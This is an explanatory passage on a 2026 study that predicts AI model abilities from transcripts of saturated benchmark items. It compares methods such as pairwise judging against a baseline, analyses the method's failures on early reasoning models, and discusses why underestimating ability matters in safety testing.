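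### Reading how a model solved a task

Tasks may still be informative after every model solves them. A transcript records a model's reasoning, messages and tool use during a task. Two models may fix the same bug and get the same score, but if one finds the cause at once and the other only after several wrong guesses, their transcripts suggest different levels of ability.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether such differences predict success on harder tasks. The researchers simulated saturation with existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, so they could check the predictions against real results. They used models from one half-year as references to predict the abilities of models from the next. An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. They used IRT to estimate each model's true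 ability from its results on the remaining, unsaturated items.

The researchers compared four methods for predicting the abilities of 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026. The methods used only transcripts of correct solutions to saturated items and the reference models' known abilities. The first method used simple features such as transcript length, and the second used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the text. In the third, a language model scored each transcript. In the fourth, pairwise judging, a language model compared two transcripts at a time for evidence of greater ability. The baseline ignored the transcripts and gave every target model the reference models' average ability.

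The table shows the average squared error of the predictions, where lower is better.

| Method | Coding | Cybersecurity | Mathematics | Science | All four fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 1.37 |
| Simple features | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | 1.69 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Single-transcript scores | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
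| Pairwise judging | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduced the typical error from 1.17 to 0.51 units of ability. It was the only method that did significantly better than the baseline when all four fields were combined. Within individual fields, its advantage was significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it assumes that new models are no better than the average old one. Suppose new models are one unit better on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The baseline's mean squared error would be 1.36, but a forecaster who knew the usual rate of progress could reduce it to 0.36 without reading any transcripts. An error of 0.26 would be a much smaller improvement over that forecast than over the baseline. A fairer test would compare pairwise judging with a forecast based on past progress.

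Much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning. Hiding it roughly tripled or quadrupled the error in science, coding and cybersecurity. Companies often keep their models' reasoning private, so the researchers also tested six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with all reasoning hidden. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline on all six, but this test covered only coding.

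The method also still needs harder tasks. The reference models' abilities were estimated from unsaturated items, and without those estimates a judge could determine only which of two transcripts looks better, not by how much. The method can keep an old benchmark useful for longer, provided that earlier models were also tested on harder tasks.

### When a new model works differently

Pairwise judging failed badly on the mathematics results of early 2025, when the first reasoning models in the study appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering, which the reference models from late 2024 did not do. The average squared error was 0.24 for three new models without such reasoning and 6.20 for five with it. The predictions for the reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. If a unit is one logit, these models would have passed 89–95% of the items they were predicted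 to have an even chance of passing.

One possible explanation is that the judge took long reasoning as a sign of difficulty. But hiding the reasoning reduced the error only to 3.37, and the drop could have been due to chance. More generally, the method learns from older models how differences between transcripts correspond to differences in ability, and that relationship may not hold for a new model that gains its ability by working in a different way.

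A large improvement doesn't necessarily cause the same failure. In the main experiment, the error of pairwise judging didn't grow as target models moved further beyond the strongest reference model. But a change in how models work wasn't the only cause of failure. Across ten earlier and later tests in science and mathematics, the method failed to beat the baseline in four, including mathematics in early 2026.

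In safety testing, underestimating a model's ability is more dangerous than overestimating it, and an underestimate would be hard to notice. When a model solves every item, none of its results contradict a low estimate. Checking the method on the reference models would only show that it works for the older type of model.

A few harder tasks could reveal the error. Suppose we estimate from a new model's transcripts that it has a 20% chance of solving each of ten such tasks. If its true ability is 2.5 logits higher than estimated, its chance on each task is about 75%, so it would probably solve seven or eight of them instead of two.
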